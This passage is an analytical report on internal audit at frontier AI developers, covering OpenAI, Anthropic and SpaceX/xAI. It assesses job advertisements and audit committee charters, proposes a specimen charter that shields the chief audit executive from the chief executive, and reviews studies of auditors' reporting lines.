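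Company statements, such as web pages, policies and published safety frameworks, come next. Most are easy to make and hard to check. The framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers deserves more weight than a web page, because a developer that doesn't follow its own framework risks a civil penalty.

Job advertisements rank lower, but they are often more specific, since a company has to tell candidates what the work is and who their boss will be. However, the company may never fill the job. Many advertisements are undated, and job boards repost them without the original date. The dates given below for advertisements are those of stored copies, so the text may be older. An advertisement for a job under an existing head of audit is better evidence of an internal audit function than one for somebody to start the team.

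Press reports are useful mainly for dates and names, such as when a company went public or who joined its audit committee. Outside ratings of developers, such as those from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, are also secondary evidence. A rater working from public documents can't detect an audit team that the company has never mentioned, so a low score on this point could mean that the company has no such team, or just as easily that it hasn't disclosed one.

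Silence is weak evidence even in the best documents. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, the list of the audit committee's main responsibilities does not include internal audit. But SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026), which took effect ten days later, has a section on it. Someone who had read only the prospectus's list might have concluded that the committee would have nothing to do with internal auditors. (The list was introduced as covering the primary responsibilities "among other things", a phrase that readers of prospectuses should take seriously.)

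### Jobs that resemble internal audit

Technology companies employ many people who test controls, and most of them work for management. OpenAI's *Head of Internal Controls*, an advertisement from 2024, describes one such job. The successful candidate would design controls as well as test them, and would answer to the Head of Technical Accounting. They would also report on the controls to the board, the audit committee and the chief financial officer, as an internal auditor might. OpenAI's *Manager, Revenue Risk & Compliance (FRM)* places the internal controls team within a larger group called Finance Risk Management. Under the Three Lines Model, the team's work is second-line work rather than internal audit, even if its head often briefs directors.

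Job titles can mislead too. One OpenAI job advertisement has "audit and controls" in the title but concerns security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which companies obtain largely to reassure customers. Another, for a manager of IT risk and controls, involves testing privileged access to Oracle's finance software. That manager would check who can change a supplier's bank details but would have no obvious reason to check who can copy a model.

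Anthropic has similar teams. In a compliance job advertisement archived in June 2026, Anthropic sought someone to run a programme of control tests and report to the Head of Integrity & Compliance. A security job advertisement archived that September describes a group within Anthropic's security team that works with internal audit to "challenge and evidence the performance of controls continuously".

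Controls teams may well be better than auditors at noticing an unusual transfer of model weights, because they watch the systems all the time and understand them. But they work for management, so a developer can have a controls team without its board having its own source of information. To find out whether it does, an outsider has to look for a team separate from the people who run the controls, and then learn who can hire and dismiss its head.

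### OpenAI

OpenAI was still privately held on 8 June 2026, when it had just filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In a confidential filing, SEC staff review a draft prospectus that the public can't read, so an outsider's evidence about OpenAI's auditors comes from its recruitment.

OpenAI advertised three jobs for leaders of its Audit Team, according to stored copies from 31 July and 5 August 2026. All three advertisements describe a "new audit function" and a mission to build internal audit "from the ground up". The one for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* is the most relevant to executive misuse. The other two cover finance, operations and compliance, and may be two versions of one job because they overlap heavily and list the same salary range.

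The phrase "from the ground up" implies that OpenAI had no established internal audit team before 2026, although it could have paid an outside firm to do some of the work. As a signatory of the EU Code of Practice, OpenAI had already committed to making someone responsible for providing assurance to the board, through internal audit or an equivalent. If it had such an arrangement before these advertisements, it was probably an equivalent rather than an internal audit team.

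The technology auditor's remit covers cybersecurity, cloud systems, software development, data and AI. The auditor would assess system logs, code repositories, security monitoring and "access models", which here means the schemes that determine who can reach which systems. The AI subjects listed include model governance, the origin and quality of data, monitoring, and human oversight.

An auditor with this remit could do much of what a check on leaders requires. They could review access controls to see whether the chief executive's account can open the storage that holds a model's weights, and review logs and monitoring to see whether anyone would notice a download. OpenAI was also offering $342,000 to $380,000 a year plus equity for this post, against $266,000 to $295,000 for the finance and compliance posts. This suggests that it wanted technical skill, which auditors need to read the original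 records themselves.

Still, the remit only makes those audits possible. OpenAI doesn't mention weights, the training process, the allocation of computing power, or executives' use of its models. An auditor could cover every subject on the list while testing only ordinary engineers' access.

The reporting line is also unclear. The auditor would support "clear, effective reporting to executive management, regulators, and the Board". OpenAI promises "independent assurance" and says the team will stay independent while working closely with management. But in the three advertisements it does not mention an audit committee or say who appoints the chief audit executive, sets the budget or approves the audit plan. When an auditor reports to both executives and the board, the executives may edit the auditor's reports before the board sees them.

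OpenAI lists all three jobs under Finance. This may only be how the careers page groups jobs. If it reflects the organisation chart, the auditors answer, for at least some purposes, to the chief financial officer, whose conduct they might need to examine. That would be normal for administrative reporting, so the listing is a reason to ask about functional reporting but doesn't prove that it is missing.

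Some of the language should make a careful director uneasy. OpenAI wants auditors who manage risk "without creating unnecessary barriers" and have a "business-enabling mindset", but such wording is common in recruitment, and an auditor who objects to everything soon loses influence. The more serious concern is that the technology auditor would "drive strong governance and oversight" of critical technology programmes and emerging AI risks. This may be a poorly worded way of saying that the auditor would audit the governance, but if it means running the governance, the auditor would be doing management's work and would later have to review it.

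OpenAI's *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* comes closer to describing an investigator. The person hired would conduct or support reviews of unusual transactions, signs of fraud and "control circumvention", and would apply forensic accounting techniques to potential misconduct. These reviews could expose a leader who diverted computing power to a private business, if the scheme left invoices or contracts. They would be unlikely to expose a leader who ran a model without its safeguards, because that leaves no financial irregularity. OpenAI's *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* mentions AI as something that finance and compliance staff use in their work, and as a tool for the auditors.

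### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading was due to start on Nasdaq the next day. The listing alone doesn't show that the company has internal auditors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes it as a controlled company, with a trust that elects most of the directors.

Anthropic's job advertisements show that it had internal auditors well before it listed. *Head of IT SOX*, stored on 8 April 2026, advertises a post on the "Internal Audit SOX team" (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act) that reports to a Head of Internal Audit, so Anthropic had at least created that position, whether or not anyone held it. In September the company was recruiting again for "our Internal Audit team", seeking a *Head of Business Controls* to lead financial audit and Sarbanes-Oxley work as it approached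 its listing. Its advertisements for compliance and security jobs also describe internal audit as a separate team that those staff inform or work with. References to the same team in several departments' advertisements are much better evidence than a single advertisement.

The advertised work concerns the company's financial accounts. The Head of IT SOX would focus on IT general controls, the rules for who can log in to a system, who can change it, and how the company approves and records those changes. Auditors test these controls because a revenue figure is unreliable if an engineer could rewrite the program that calculates it unnoticed. The same methods would easily apply to model weights, since both cases involve checking who has permissions against who needs them. But the Sarbanes-Oxley tests may not cover a server that holds weights.

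Anthropic charges many customers by how much they use its models, so the systems that count usage feed into its revenue. An auditor checking that the company bills for everything it should might find heavy use that nobody paid for, including use by a leader. But staff at an AI developer run models internally all day for legitimate reasons, so unbilled use alone would hardly stand out.

Anthropic's Head of IT SOX would report on the state of compliance to "leadership, the Board, and Audit Committee". This is a clearer link to independent directors than anything in OpenAI's advertisements, but it covers only one subject and one employee below the chief audit executive. The advertisement doesn't say whom the chief audit executive reports to, or whether the audit committee could block their dismissal by the chief executive. Readers can look for those details in the audit committee's charter and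 the management chapter of the prospectus.

The same advertisement shows that a function called internal audit can take on much of management's work. The Head of IT SOX would "design, implement, and monitor" controls, oversee fixes, and also test whether the controls work. Companies preparing to list often combine these tasks because few of their staff understand Sarbanes-Oxley. The team then has a conflict of interest because it tests its own work. That is tolerable for billing software, where external auditors may check the result, but it would be more serious if Anthropic later made the same team responsible for the controls on access to model weights.

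### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, and listed on Nasdaq in June. Its audit committee's charter is the strongest piece of evidence about internal audit at these three developers. Under the charter, the committee oversees the performance of the company's internal audit function. It meets with the head of internal audit to discuss the annual audit plan, whether the auditors have adequate resources, and the results of their work. It also meets separately with the head of internal audit from time to time, and can hire outside lawyers and experts at the company's expense.

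The committee has much more power over the outside accounting firm than over the internal auditors. The charter makes the committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the firm, which reports directly to the committee. The committee can also replace the firm when appropriate. For the internal auditors, it can only "review and discuss". The charter doesn't say who appoints, pays or removes the chief audit executive, and it doesn't require the committee to approve the audit plan, so those decisions could rest with management by default. SpaceX has given its internal auditors regular access to the directors, which is valuable, but the charter doesn't establish functional reporting.

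An earlier advertisement gives a worse impression. SpaceX's *Head of Internal Audit*, which was on a job board on 20 January 2026, says the chief audit executive presents findings to "executive leadership" and makes recommendations to senior management. It doesn't mention the board or an audit committee. The person would also oversee the design, testing and repair of financial controls, the same mixture of duties as at Anthropic. The charter came later and is better evidence, so the advertisement shouldn't count for much on its own. But the two are compatible, because a chief audit executive could take findings to executives first and discuss the results with the committee afterwards.

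Pay may indicate the status of internal audit. SpaceX offered its chief audit executive a base salary of $185,000 to $230,000, while Anthropic offered $300,000 to $360,000 for a job one level below its own chief audit executive. Both companies also mentioned equity, and salaries at a rocket manufacturer may differ for many reasons. Still, pay is probably related to status, and UK bank auditors lacked the status to challenge the front line, according to the parliamentary inquiry of 2013.

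The charter makes the committee responsible for overseeing risk management, "including data privacy, data security and artificial intelligence". It is good for a developer to assign oversight of AI risk to a named group of directors. But the committee reviews how management assesses that risk, and the charter does not direct the internal auditors to examine it. The January advertisement lists audits of sales, purchasing, treasury, tax, accounting and IT systems. It does not list AI models, which is unsurprising because SpaceX wrote it before it owned xAI. The auditors may have added them since.

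Two other provisions could apply to leaders' conduct. The committee reviews transactions between SpaceX and its insiders, which would matter if Elon Musk, the chief executive, wanted one of his other companies to use xAI's computing power. It also sets up and oversees procedures for handling reports of possible misconduct, including breaches of the company's code of conduct. The first provision depends on someone declaring the transaction, and the second on someone reporting the misconduct.

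The prospectus named only two expected members of the audit committee, and SpaceX planned to find a third within the year that the listing rules allow. Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia filled the seat less than a week after the offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). More than two decades earlier, he was PayPal's chief financial officer while Musk was its chief executive. He counts as independent under the listing rules, but an outsider who wants to know how the committee would treat a report about Musk should look at its members as well as its charter.

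### Applying the method to other developers

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are listed on Nasdaq, so each must have a written audit committee charter. As in SpaceX's case, a reader can compare the committee's powers over the internal auditors with its powers over the outside audit firm. The important provisions cover appointing and removing the chief audit executive and approving the internal audit plan and budget.

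The last two questions, on AI risk and leaders' own use, are harder to answer for these companies. Each runs many businesses, and a group-wide audit team could spend years on advertising, retail or cloud services without looking at who can copy a model. A reference to "artificial intelligence" or "cybersecurity" in a charter wouldn't show that the auditors examine access to models. A statement that they test privileged access to model weights, including top executives' access, would be better evidence. For Google, the evidence would also have to show that the group's auditors can access the systems of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

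Zhipu and MiniMax are easier to check. Under Hong Kong's "comply or explain" rule, their annual corporate governance reports should show whether they have an internal audit function. If a report explains why the company has none, that would be good evidence of absence, which is rare in this field.

At the end of 2025, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all privately held. No stock exchange requires a private company to adopt an audit committee charter, and a private company has no prospectus unless it is preparing to sell shares. Outsiders have to rely on company statements, job advertisements and press reports. Mistral has signed the EU Code of Practice, so its account of who provides assurance to its board would be worth reading. A very small laboratory may reasonably have no audit department, and it is more useful to find out whether its directors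 ever commission an independent check.

Investors, large customers and regulators can often learn more by asking the developer than by reading public documents. A developer with a sound internal audit arrangement should be able to show them its audit charter and the record of who approved the chief audit executive's appointment. A refusal is stronger evidence that the developer lacks such an arrangement than a prospectus that doesn't mention internal audit.

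The table gives the findings for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. "Not established" means that the evidence described above doesn't settle the matter either way.

| Developer and main evidence | Function exists | Reports to the audit committee | Covers AI risk | Covers leaders' own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: job advertisements, July and August 2026 | Yes, newly formed | Not established; the auditors' reports go to executives, regulators and the board | Yes, as advertised, including AI governance, access and logs | Not established; no mention in the advertisements |
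| Anthropic: job advertisements, April to September 2026 | Yes | Partly; the committee receives reports on Sarbanes-Oxley work, but the chief audit executive's own reporting line is not established | Not established; the advertised audits concern financial reporting | Not established; no mention in the advertisements |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI: audit committee charter, June 2026 | Yes | Partly; the committee discusses plans, resources and results and meets the chief audit executive privately, with no stated power to appoint or remove | Not established for the auditors; the committee itself oversees AI risk | Not established; no mention in the charter |

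## Setting up a reporting line the chief executive cannot cut

The public record doesn't show who can hire, pay or dismiss the chief audit executive at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. Whether a reporting line to the audit committee would survive a dispute with the chief executive depends largely on who holds those powers. Domain III of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, covers how a board should authorise, position and oversee its internal auditors.

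Domain III places its formal requirements on the chief audit executive and lists what the board and senior managers should do as separate "essential conditions". If the board or senior managers reject a condition, the chief audit executive must explain how its absence would affect the internal audit function. All three may then agree that the condition is unnecessary, as long as the chief audit executive documents the reason and whatever compensates for the missing condition. A chief audit executive who disagrees can conclude that the function does not conform to the Standards, and should keep a record for the outside assessor, whose review may be up to five years away.

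A chief executive who dislikes a condition therefore needs both the board and the auditor to agree to drop it. Directors may agree if the auditor doesn't object, and a newly hired auditor may not resist much. The Standards allow this because they rely on cooperation. The IIA's *Governing the Internal Audit Function*, a guide for directors, describes a "three-way partnership" between the board, management and the auditors. A board worried about executive misuse can use most of Domain III, but it should make the conditions binding in its own audit charter.

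### Mandate and charter

The mandate sets out the auditors' authority, role and responsibilities. Senior managers comment on it, and the board approves it as part of the charter. The IIA does not prescribe the mandate's scope, which may cover every activity, asset and person in the company, or only some divisions or kinds of work, such as work on the financial statements.

A chief executive could restrict auditors' access without obstructing anybody, by narrowing their mandate. At a company preparing to list, a mandate limited to Sarbanes-Oxley testing looks reasonable, and the advertised audit work at Anthropic and SpaceX already tends toward such testing. The Standards' provision for unrestricted access covers only what auditors need "to fulfill the internal audit mandate", so auditors whose mandate is the accounts have no claim under it to the logs of the servers that hold model weights.

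The chief audit executive should formally consider at least once a year whether the mandate needs to change. A change of senior managers, a large acquisition such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI, or a new law such as SB 53 for any large developer in California would be a reason to revisit it.

The charter must cover the purpose of internal auditing, a commitment to the Standards, the mandate, and the function's position and reporting relationships. Unrestricted access, safeguards for independence and the handling of disagreements with management are only suggested topics, so a charter can meet the minimum without a separate clause on any of them. The chief audit executive must discuss the draft with senior management, which gives executives a chance to soften it before the directors vote. It would be safer for the audit committee chair to control the draft, with advice from a lawyer who does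 no other work for the company.

In the Standards, "board" normally means a board of directors or an audit committee, but where neither exists, the term can mean the head of the organisation. A laboratory set up without a real board could therefore have its auditors report to the chief executive and still claim to follow the Standards.

### Appointment and removal

Under the IIA's conditions, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and senior management gives its views. Authorising an appointment is weaker than making one, because a chief executive could run the search and bring the directors a single candidate, perhaps a former colleague. The Standards call for the board to be involved in recruitment, but they only suggest that directors consider reading résumés and joining interviews.

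Removal has a similar gap, since an executive can get rid of an auditor without dismissing them, by negotiating a resignation, moving them to another post, or appointing a new manager above them. The Standards ask the board to keep the auditor senior enough to work without interference, so a demotion would breach that condition, but the directors have to notice it. If the post falls vacant, the board should appoint someone in the interim. There is no deadline, and a vacancy would suit an executive with something to hide.

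### Pay and budget

The Standards are weakest on pay. The board decides whether to appoint or remove the chief audit executive, with advice from managers, but managers decide performance reviews and pay, and the board only provides "input to senior management". A survey by the IIA's research foundation, summarised in *Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026), defines functional reporting to include evaluating the chief audit executive and overseeing their pay. A company can therefore conform to the Standards without meeting the definition used in the profession's own research.

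This matters more at an AI developer than at most companies, because equity may make up a large part of a senior employee's pay. A chief executive who decides the size of next year's grant can punish an auditor without dismissing them or writing anything down. Employees also normally lose their unvested shares when they leave, which gives the auditor another reason to avoid conflict with the chief executive.

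The board has more control over internal audit's budget, because it approves both the budget and the staffing plan. The chief audit executive must tell the board how a shortage of resources would affect the work. The IIA treats a cut that leaves auditors unable to do the work set out in their charter as a possible impairment of their independence. But an executive can still do a lot of damage between approvals by freezing recruitment or refusing to pay for a specialist. Under the Standards, the chief audit executive also judges how much budget detail the board sees.

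A chief executive who cut internal audit's budget now would not look suspicious, because such cuts have become more common. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025 and found that 19% had lost budget over the previous year, up from 11% a year earlier. Thirty percent considered their funding insufficient. Among audit heads who described their function as closely aligned with the company's strategy, 59% had mostly or completely sufficient funding, against 29% of those who called it only somewhat aligned. Executives may fund auditors they find useful, or well-funded auditors may feel better aligned. Either way, auditing the chief executive's own conduct is unlikely to make the function seem much more aligned.

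### Private meetings and outside review

The board should meet the chief audit executive periodically without senior managers present. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and calls quarterly meetings a leading practice. Most companies could easily arrange this, since in the Internal Audit Foundation's Pulse survey, 52% of audit committees met more than four times a year and 89% of chief audit executives had attended every meeting.

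Communication with management around the meeting is a bigger problem. The chief audit executive must coordinate communications to the board with senior management, would typically discuss disagreements with managers before taking them to directors, and should normally tell managers about private sessions. The Standards make an exception to the last of these when the conversation concerns a senior manager's impropriety, but using it could alert the chief executive. If the auditor briefs the chief executive after every private session and then one day doesn't, the chief executive can guess why. It would be better to hold the sessions on a fixed schedule and keep all of them confidential.

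An outside assessor must review the internal audit function at least once every five years, and at least one member of the review team must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification. The auditors may instead assess themselves and have an outsider validate the result. The board should approve the plan and receive the complete results directly from the assessor, so managers can't edit them. OpenAI's audit function was new in 2026, so it could follow the five-year rule and still have no outside review until 2031. The IIA suggests reviewing sooner after a change of leadership or heavy staff turnover, both of which are common at AI developers.

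Senior management helps set the scope of the review, so an executive could steer it towards working papers and productivity and away from whether anyone has pressured the auditors. The committee should ask the assessor about such pressure directly.

### Why there are two lines, and which executive gets the second

Directors are part-time and can't approve holidays or sort out a laptop, so an executive is given some authority over the auditor, even though the auditor might have to investigate executives. Auditors also need enough standing inside the company to get into meetings and question senior people. The previous edition of the Standards, reproduced in *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, called for direct and unrestricted access to both senior management and the board, and offered a dual-reporting relationship as a way to achieve it.

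The Internal Audit Foundation's Pulse survey gives the latest North American figures. Financial firms appear separately, so the listed and private rows exclude them.

| Audit heads surveyed | Functional line to the board or audit committee | Administrative line to the finance chief | Administrative line to the chief executive | Administrative line to another executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 85% | 38% | 35% | 23% |
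| Listed companies | 95% | 78% | 9% | 11% |
| Private companies | 83% | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| Financial firms | 95% | 21% | 47% | 28% |

The private-company row is only a rough guide because it rests on 29 responses. About one in six of those audit heads reported functionally to an executive, so for the purpose of checking executives, their boards had no independent auditor. In the whole sample, 4% reported to the board or its audit committee even for administration, so it is possible, but rare, to have no administrative line to an executive.

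The IIA considers it leading practice for the chief audit executive to report administratively to the chief executive, because this gives the auditor the status to challenge everyone else. It accepts reporting to another senior officer if there are safeguards. Its example of a bad arrangement is a chief audit executive who reports to the finance chief and audits the treasury that the finance chief runs. The warning applies only to executives other than the chief executive, presumably because every department ultimately reports to the chief executive. The recommended arrangement is sensible if the main worry is misconduct within a department, but if the main worry is the chief executive, it has the auditor reporting to the person they may have to investigate.

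Listed companies usually choose the finance chief to supervise internal audit, and OpenAI's careers page lists its audit jobs under Finance. Finance chiefs rarely handle model weights, so they have less to hide about them than a head of research would. But they approve spending on computing power, so they are a poor choice to supervise an audit of whether a leader diverted that computing power. Because of their background, they may also steer the auditors towards accounting work.

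A general counsel is used to confidential investigations and owes professional duties to the company rather than to its chief executive. The drawback is that the same lawyer may be defending the company's conduct to regulators, and could restrict an awkward draft by labelling it legally privileged. (The privilege belongs to the company, so this shouldn't keep a draft from the directors, though it may slow it down.)

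For a developer concerned about its leaders, the general counsel is probably the least bad of the three. But the choice matters less if the administrative line carries no real power, for example if the executive only processes the auditor's expenses and leave. That executive could still be a nuisance, but would be less able to end the auditor's career than one who also writes the auditor's appraisal.

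### In-house, co-sourced or outsourced

The board also has to decide who does the auditing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements for an AI developer: a team of employees, an outside provider, and a co-sourced team in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists for particular audits. It rates each for risks involving independence, skill, secrecy and cost.

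Auditors employed by the company are the best option for secrecy, because they work within its existing security and no information has to leave the company. They also know how the company works in practice. However, outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially, and few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Recruiting from the developer's own safety or engineering teams helps with the skills shortage, but those recruits need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped to design.

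An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods and experience from other companies. It may know less about the technology than the developer's own staff. It is also the worst option for secrecy, because the company must either share sensitive material or limit the audit. Gomez and colleagues rate the risk to independence as low, but warn about firms that also sell consultancy or tools to the company they audit.

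They prefer co-sourcing, which they rate as medium risk for secrecy and low for every other risk. They give the example of Monzo, a British digital bank, which moved from fully outsourced internal audit to co-sourced and then to largely in-house between 2018 and 2024. Monzo's case shows that a young company can start internal audit before it can build a whole department, though not whether the bank's audits improved along the way.

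The independence ratings need some adjustment for executive misuse because they give a lot of weight to how credible the audit looks to outsiders. A check on the chief executive depends more on who hires the auditors and renews their contract. An outside firm that the finance chief selects, and that hopes to sell the company tax advice next year, may be easier to influence than an employee whom only the audit committee can dismiss.

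Secrecy can also undermine the audit. Under co-sourcing, a developer could restrict the most sensitive material to its own auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone, and give the outside specialists validated answers to their questions. Gomez and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, as a precedent. It reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk mainly from the company's responses to detailed assumptions, without directly inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence. That may be adequate when nobody suspects the people who supply the answers, but in an audit of the chief executive, those people work for the person being audited. The specialists should be able to inspect original records on the company's own machines, and at least two in-house auditors should have full access, so that removing one person doesn't end the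 inquiry.

### Audit heads who also run risk or compliance

In the Internal Audit Foundation's Pulse survey, 86% of chief audit executives were responsible for something besides internal audit. Fraud investigation was the most common extra duty, at 47%, and 36% ran the ethics or whistleblower programme. The share responsible for enterprise risk management rose from 27% in 2021 to 34% in 2025, according to the foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026).

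The Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a worldwide survey from late 2025, asked a narrower question and found a lower figure. In that survey, 32% of respondents said the audit head oversaw or had duties in any second-line function. Of those audit heads, 57% had duties in enterprise risk management, 39% in compliance and 12% in cyber or information security. The last group is only about 4% of the whole sample, but it is the most concerning at an AI developer, where the security team controls who can access the model weights.

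The argument for combining the roles is mostly practical. Respondents who favoured closer integration thought it widened coverage of risks, cut duplicated work and gave the board a clearer picture. A small company may not be able to afford two departments. In its press release, the foundation describes the threat to independence as largely theoretical.

But one in five respondents saw a risk in shared responsibilities. They described auditors who designed the controls they later tested, took on continuous monitoring that belonged to management, or filled gaps that no other department covered. Some audit heads reported to management functionally as well as administratively for their risk or compliance work. An auditor could miss a leader's misuse of AI in the same ways.

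The IIA requires the charter to document any continuing second role the chief audit executive holds and its safeguards, including another source of assurance over that work. If the role is temporary, a third party must cover assurance for the area while it lasts and for 12 months afterwards. A chief executive could exploit this rule by asking the chief audit executive to run security compliance "just until we hire someone". The auditor might well be flattered by the request, but accepting it would disqualify them from auditing security compliance for the length of the job plus a year.

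The Society for Corporate Governance's *IIA Statement of Position re ERM Society Comment Letter* (2026) argues that guidance on internal audit and risk management should describe roles in general terms and not prescribe structures, because organisations vary so widely. That is reasonable for guidance covering every kind of organisation, but a single AI developer can be stricter and should bar its auditors from running security, safety, risk or compliance. Whether internal audit should run the whistleblower channel is harder to decide. If it does, complaints about leaders reach someone with a line to the board, whereas human resources and the legal department answer to the chief executive. That benefit seems worth the cost of hiring an outsider to audit the channel.

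### A specimen charter

Suppose a developer has about 3,000 staff, an audit committee of independent directors and a security team that answers to the chief executive. Organisations with up to 5,000 staff in the Internal Audit Foundation's Pulse survey had an average of 7.7 internal auditors, so a team of eight would be typical. Listed companies planned to spend 34% of their audit effort on financial reporting and 16% on cybersecurity and IT combined. At those rates, nearly three of the eight auditors would work on financial reporting and just over one on the systems where a leader's misuse of a model would leave traces. The developer would need outside specialists to work alongside its own auditors, and a way to pay them without an executive's approval.

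The clauses below are examples for such a company. They go further than the Standards in several places, and a lawyer would need to adapt them to the company's bylaws and employment contracts.

| Specimen clause | Pressure it resists |
|---|---|
| Internal audit may examine every activity, system, asset and person in the company and its subsidiaries, including the founders, the chief executive and anyone acting for them. Only the audit committee may narrow this scope, and it must record its reasons. | A mandate confined to the accounts, or an exemption for a leader's special project |
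| Auditors may read original records directly, including access logs. If anyone withholds a record for more than three working days, the chief audit executive informs the committee's chair. | Stalling, and summaries that someone has edited |
| The committee alone selects, appoints, suspends, reassigns and removes the chief audit executive, and hears them in private before any removal. It fills a vacancy within ten working days, with an interim head if necessary. | Dismissal, a sideways move, a hand-picked candidate or an empty post |
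| The committee reviews the chief audit executive's performance and sets their salary, bonus and equity. After a removal, equity continues to vest unless the committee finds serious misconduct. | A poor appraisal, a smaller share grant or the threat of losing unvested shares |
| The committee approves the budget, the headcount and a reserve for outside lawyers and technical specialists. The chief audit executive may spend the reserve without an executive's approval. No freeze or cut applies without the committee's consent. | Starving an inquiry of money or expertise halfway through |
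| The general counsel handles the chief audit executive's leave and routine expenses, and has no say over audits, findings or staff appraisals. Bills for confidential work go to the committee's chair. | Control through the administrative line, and clues in expense claims |
| The committee meets the chief audit executive privately every quarter. Neither tells management what they discussed unless the chair agrees. | Advance warning to the person under examination |
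| Internal auditors do not run security, safety, risk or compliance work, even temporarily. | A flattering extra job that disqualifies the auditor |
| Every two years the committee hires an outside assessor, who asks the auditors in confidence about interference and reports directly to the committee. | Quiet pressure that nobody records |
| Only the committee may amend this charter. The company publishes the charter, and publishes any amendment within 30 days. | Rewriting the rules once an inquiry has begun |

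Some executives would object that a charter like this treats them as suspects. Most of the clauses would not affect an ordinary audit of, say, supplier payments, and the auditors would still discuss its findings with the managers concerned. The committee could still dismiss a chief audit executive who was bad at the job.

The clauses on removing the auditor and amending the charter matter most, because a chief executive who can replace the auditor or rewrite the charter can undo the rest. Publishing the charter strengthens both clauses, since investors and regulators would see any change, and most developers would not want to explain why their auditors had lost access to the logs. The charter still depends on directors to enforce it, and a chief executive who controls the board could replace the committee without changing any clause.

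## What studies show about auditors who report to the audit committee

The usual argument for having auditors report to the audit committee assumes that people speak more freely about executives who aren't their bosses. Researchers have tested this with experiments, company records and surveys, nearly all about accounting. The results are weaker than the standard advice implies, and reporting to the committee has little consistent effect on its own. Auditors' skill, career prospects and fear of reprisals seem to matter at least as much.

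### Experiments on the reporting line

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) reports an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. Some auditors reported to the audit committee and others to management, and the researchers also varied the level of risk. Auditors saw more personal threat in reporting high risk to the committee than to management, so they gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the committee.

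This conflicts with the IIA's advice, since reporting to the directors is supposed to make bad news easier to deliver. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, quotes the paper's explanation that auditors feared "over-reaction" by the committee and reprisals from management. An auditor may settle a worry with a manager in one conversation, but directors who hear of it may open an inquiry, and the manager can probably guess who prompted it.

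Ege infers that reporting to the audit committee can backfire when auditors have no protection from reprisals, for example when the committee doesn't control the chief audit executive's appointment and pay. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to prefer a strong audit charter to a token one. But Norman and colleagues compared reporting lines, not degrees of protection. Their participants also had nothing at stake, and rating the risk of fraud is a much smaller step than accusing a particular executive.

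Later experiments have produced mixed results. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked internal auditors whether a flaw in a company's controls was a "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that a major error in the accounts could go unnoticed. They varied whether management or the audit committee had the main influence over internal audit, and whether the flaw lay in a specific process or in the "tone at the top", the example senior people set.

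Auditors were somewhat less likely to call a process flaw a material weakness when management had the main influence, which supports the standard advice. But they were less likely to apply that label to a bad tone at the top than to a process flaw. Gramling and Schneider also warn that auditors overseen by the committee may under-report weaknesses in the committee itself. They acknowledge that their participants' pay and jobs were not at risk, and that the results may not apply beyond the company in the case.

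At an AI developer, a chief executive who ignores the rules on copying model weights is a tone-at-the-top problem. If auditors behave as they did in this experiment, they might report the missing approval but play down the chief executive's instruction to skip it.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The auditors rated the investment's risks and recommended for or against it. In companies where internal audit was a career in itself, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings. In companies where internal audit was a route to management jobs, auditors who reported to management gave ratings closer to what management would have liked than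 those who reported to the audit committee.

Hoos and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management, even though it was management that wanted the investment. As in the 2010 result, auditors seemed to soften their message when directors were the audience. But advice on an investment is consulting work, and the case didn't require anyone to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing.

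An audit committee with more financial expertise doesn't necessarily make internal auditors stricter either. Norman, Rose and Suh (2011), in *The Effects of Disclosure Type and Audit Committee Expertise*, tested 25 chief audit executives and 48 of their deputies. Each read about a company that had understated its lease obligations and chose how much of the error management must correct. Some were told that the audit committee had a lot of financial expertise, and others that it had little. Participants thought the expert committee had more power over management, but those who were given one didn't demand larger corrections. Participants also let more of the error pass when it appeared only in a footnote than when it affected the balance sheet.

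In that case study, senior management needed the audit committee's approval to appoint or dismiss internal auditors, which is close to the IIA's condition that the board authorise such decisions. The experiment therefore suggests that a knowledgeable committee with a veto may not be enough to change what auditors do, at least in a dispute over a lease.

The reporting line has a clearer effect on outsiders. James surveyed bank lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* and found that they expected less protection against fraudulent accounts from in-house auditors who reported to senior management than from those who reported solely to the audit committee. The lenders gave their impressions and had no evidence about how the auditors behaved, so a company could gain credibility from the reporting line without its auditors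 becoming any bolder.

### Auditors who expect to become managers

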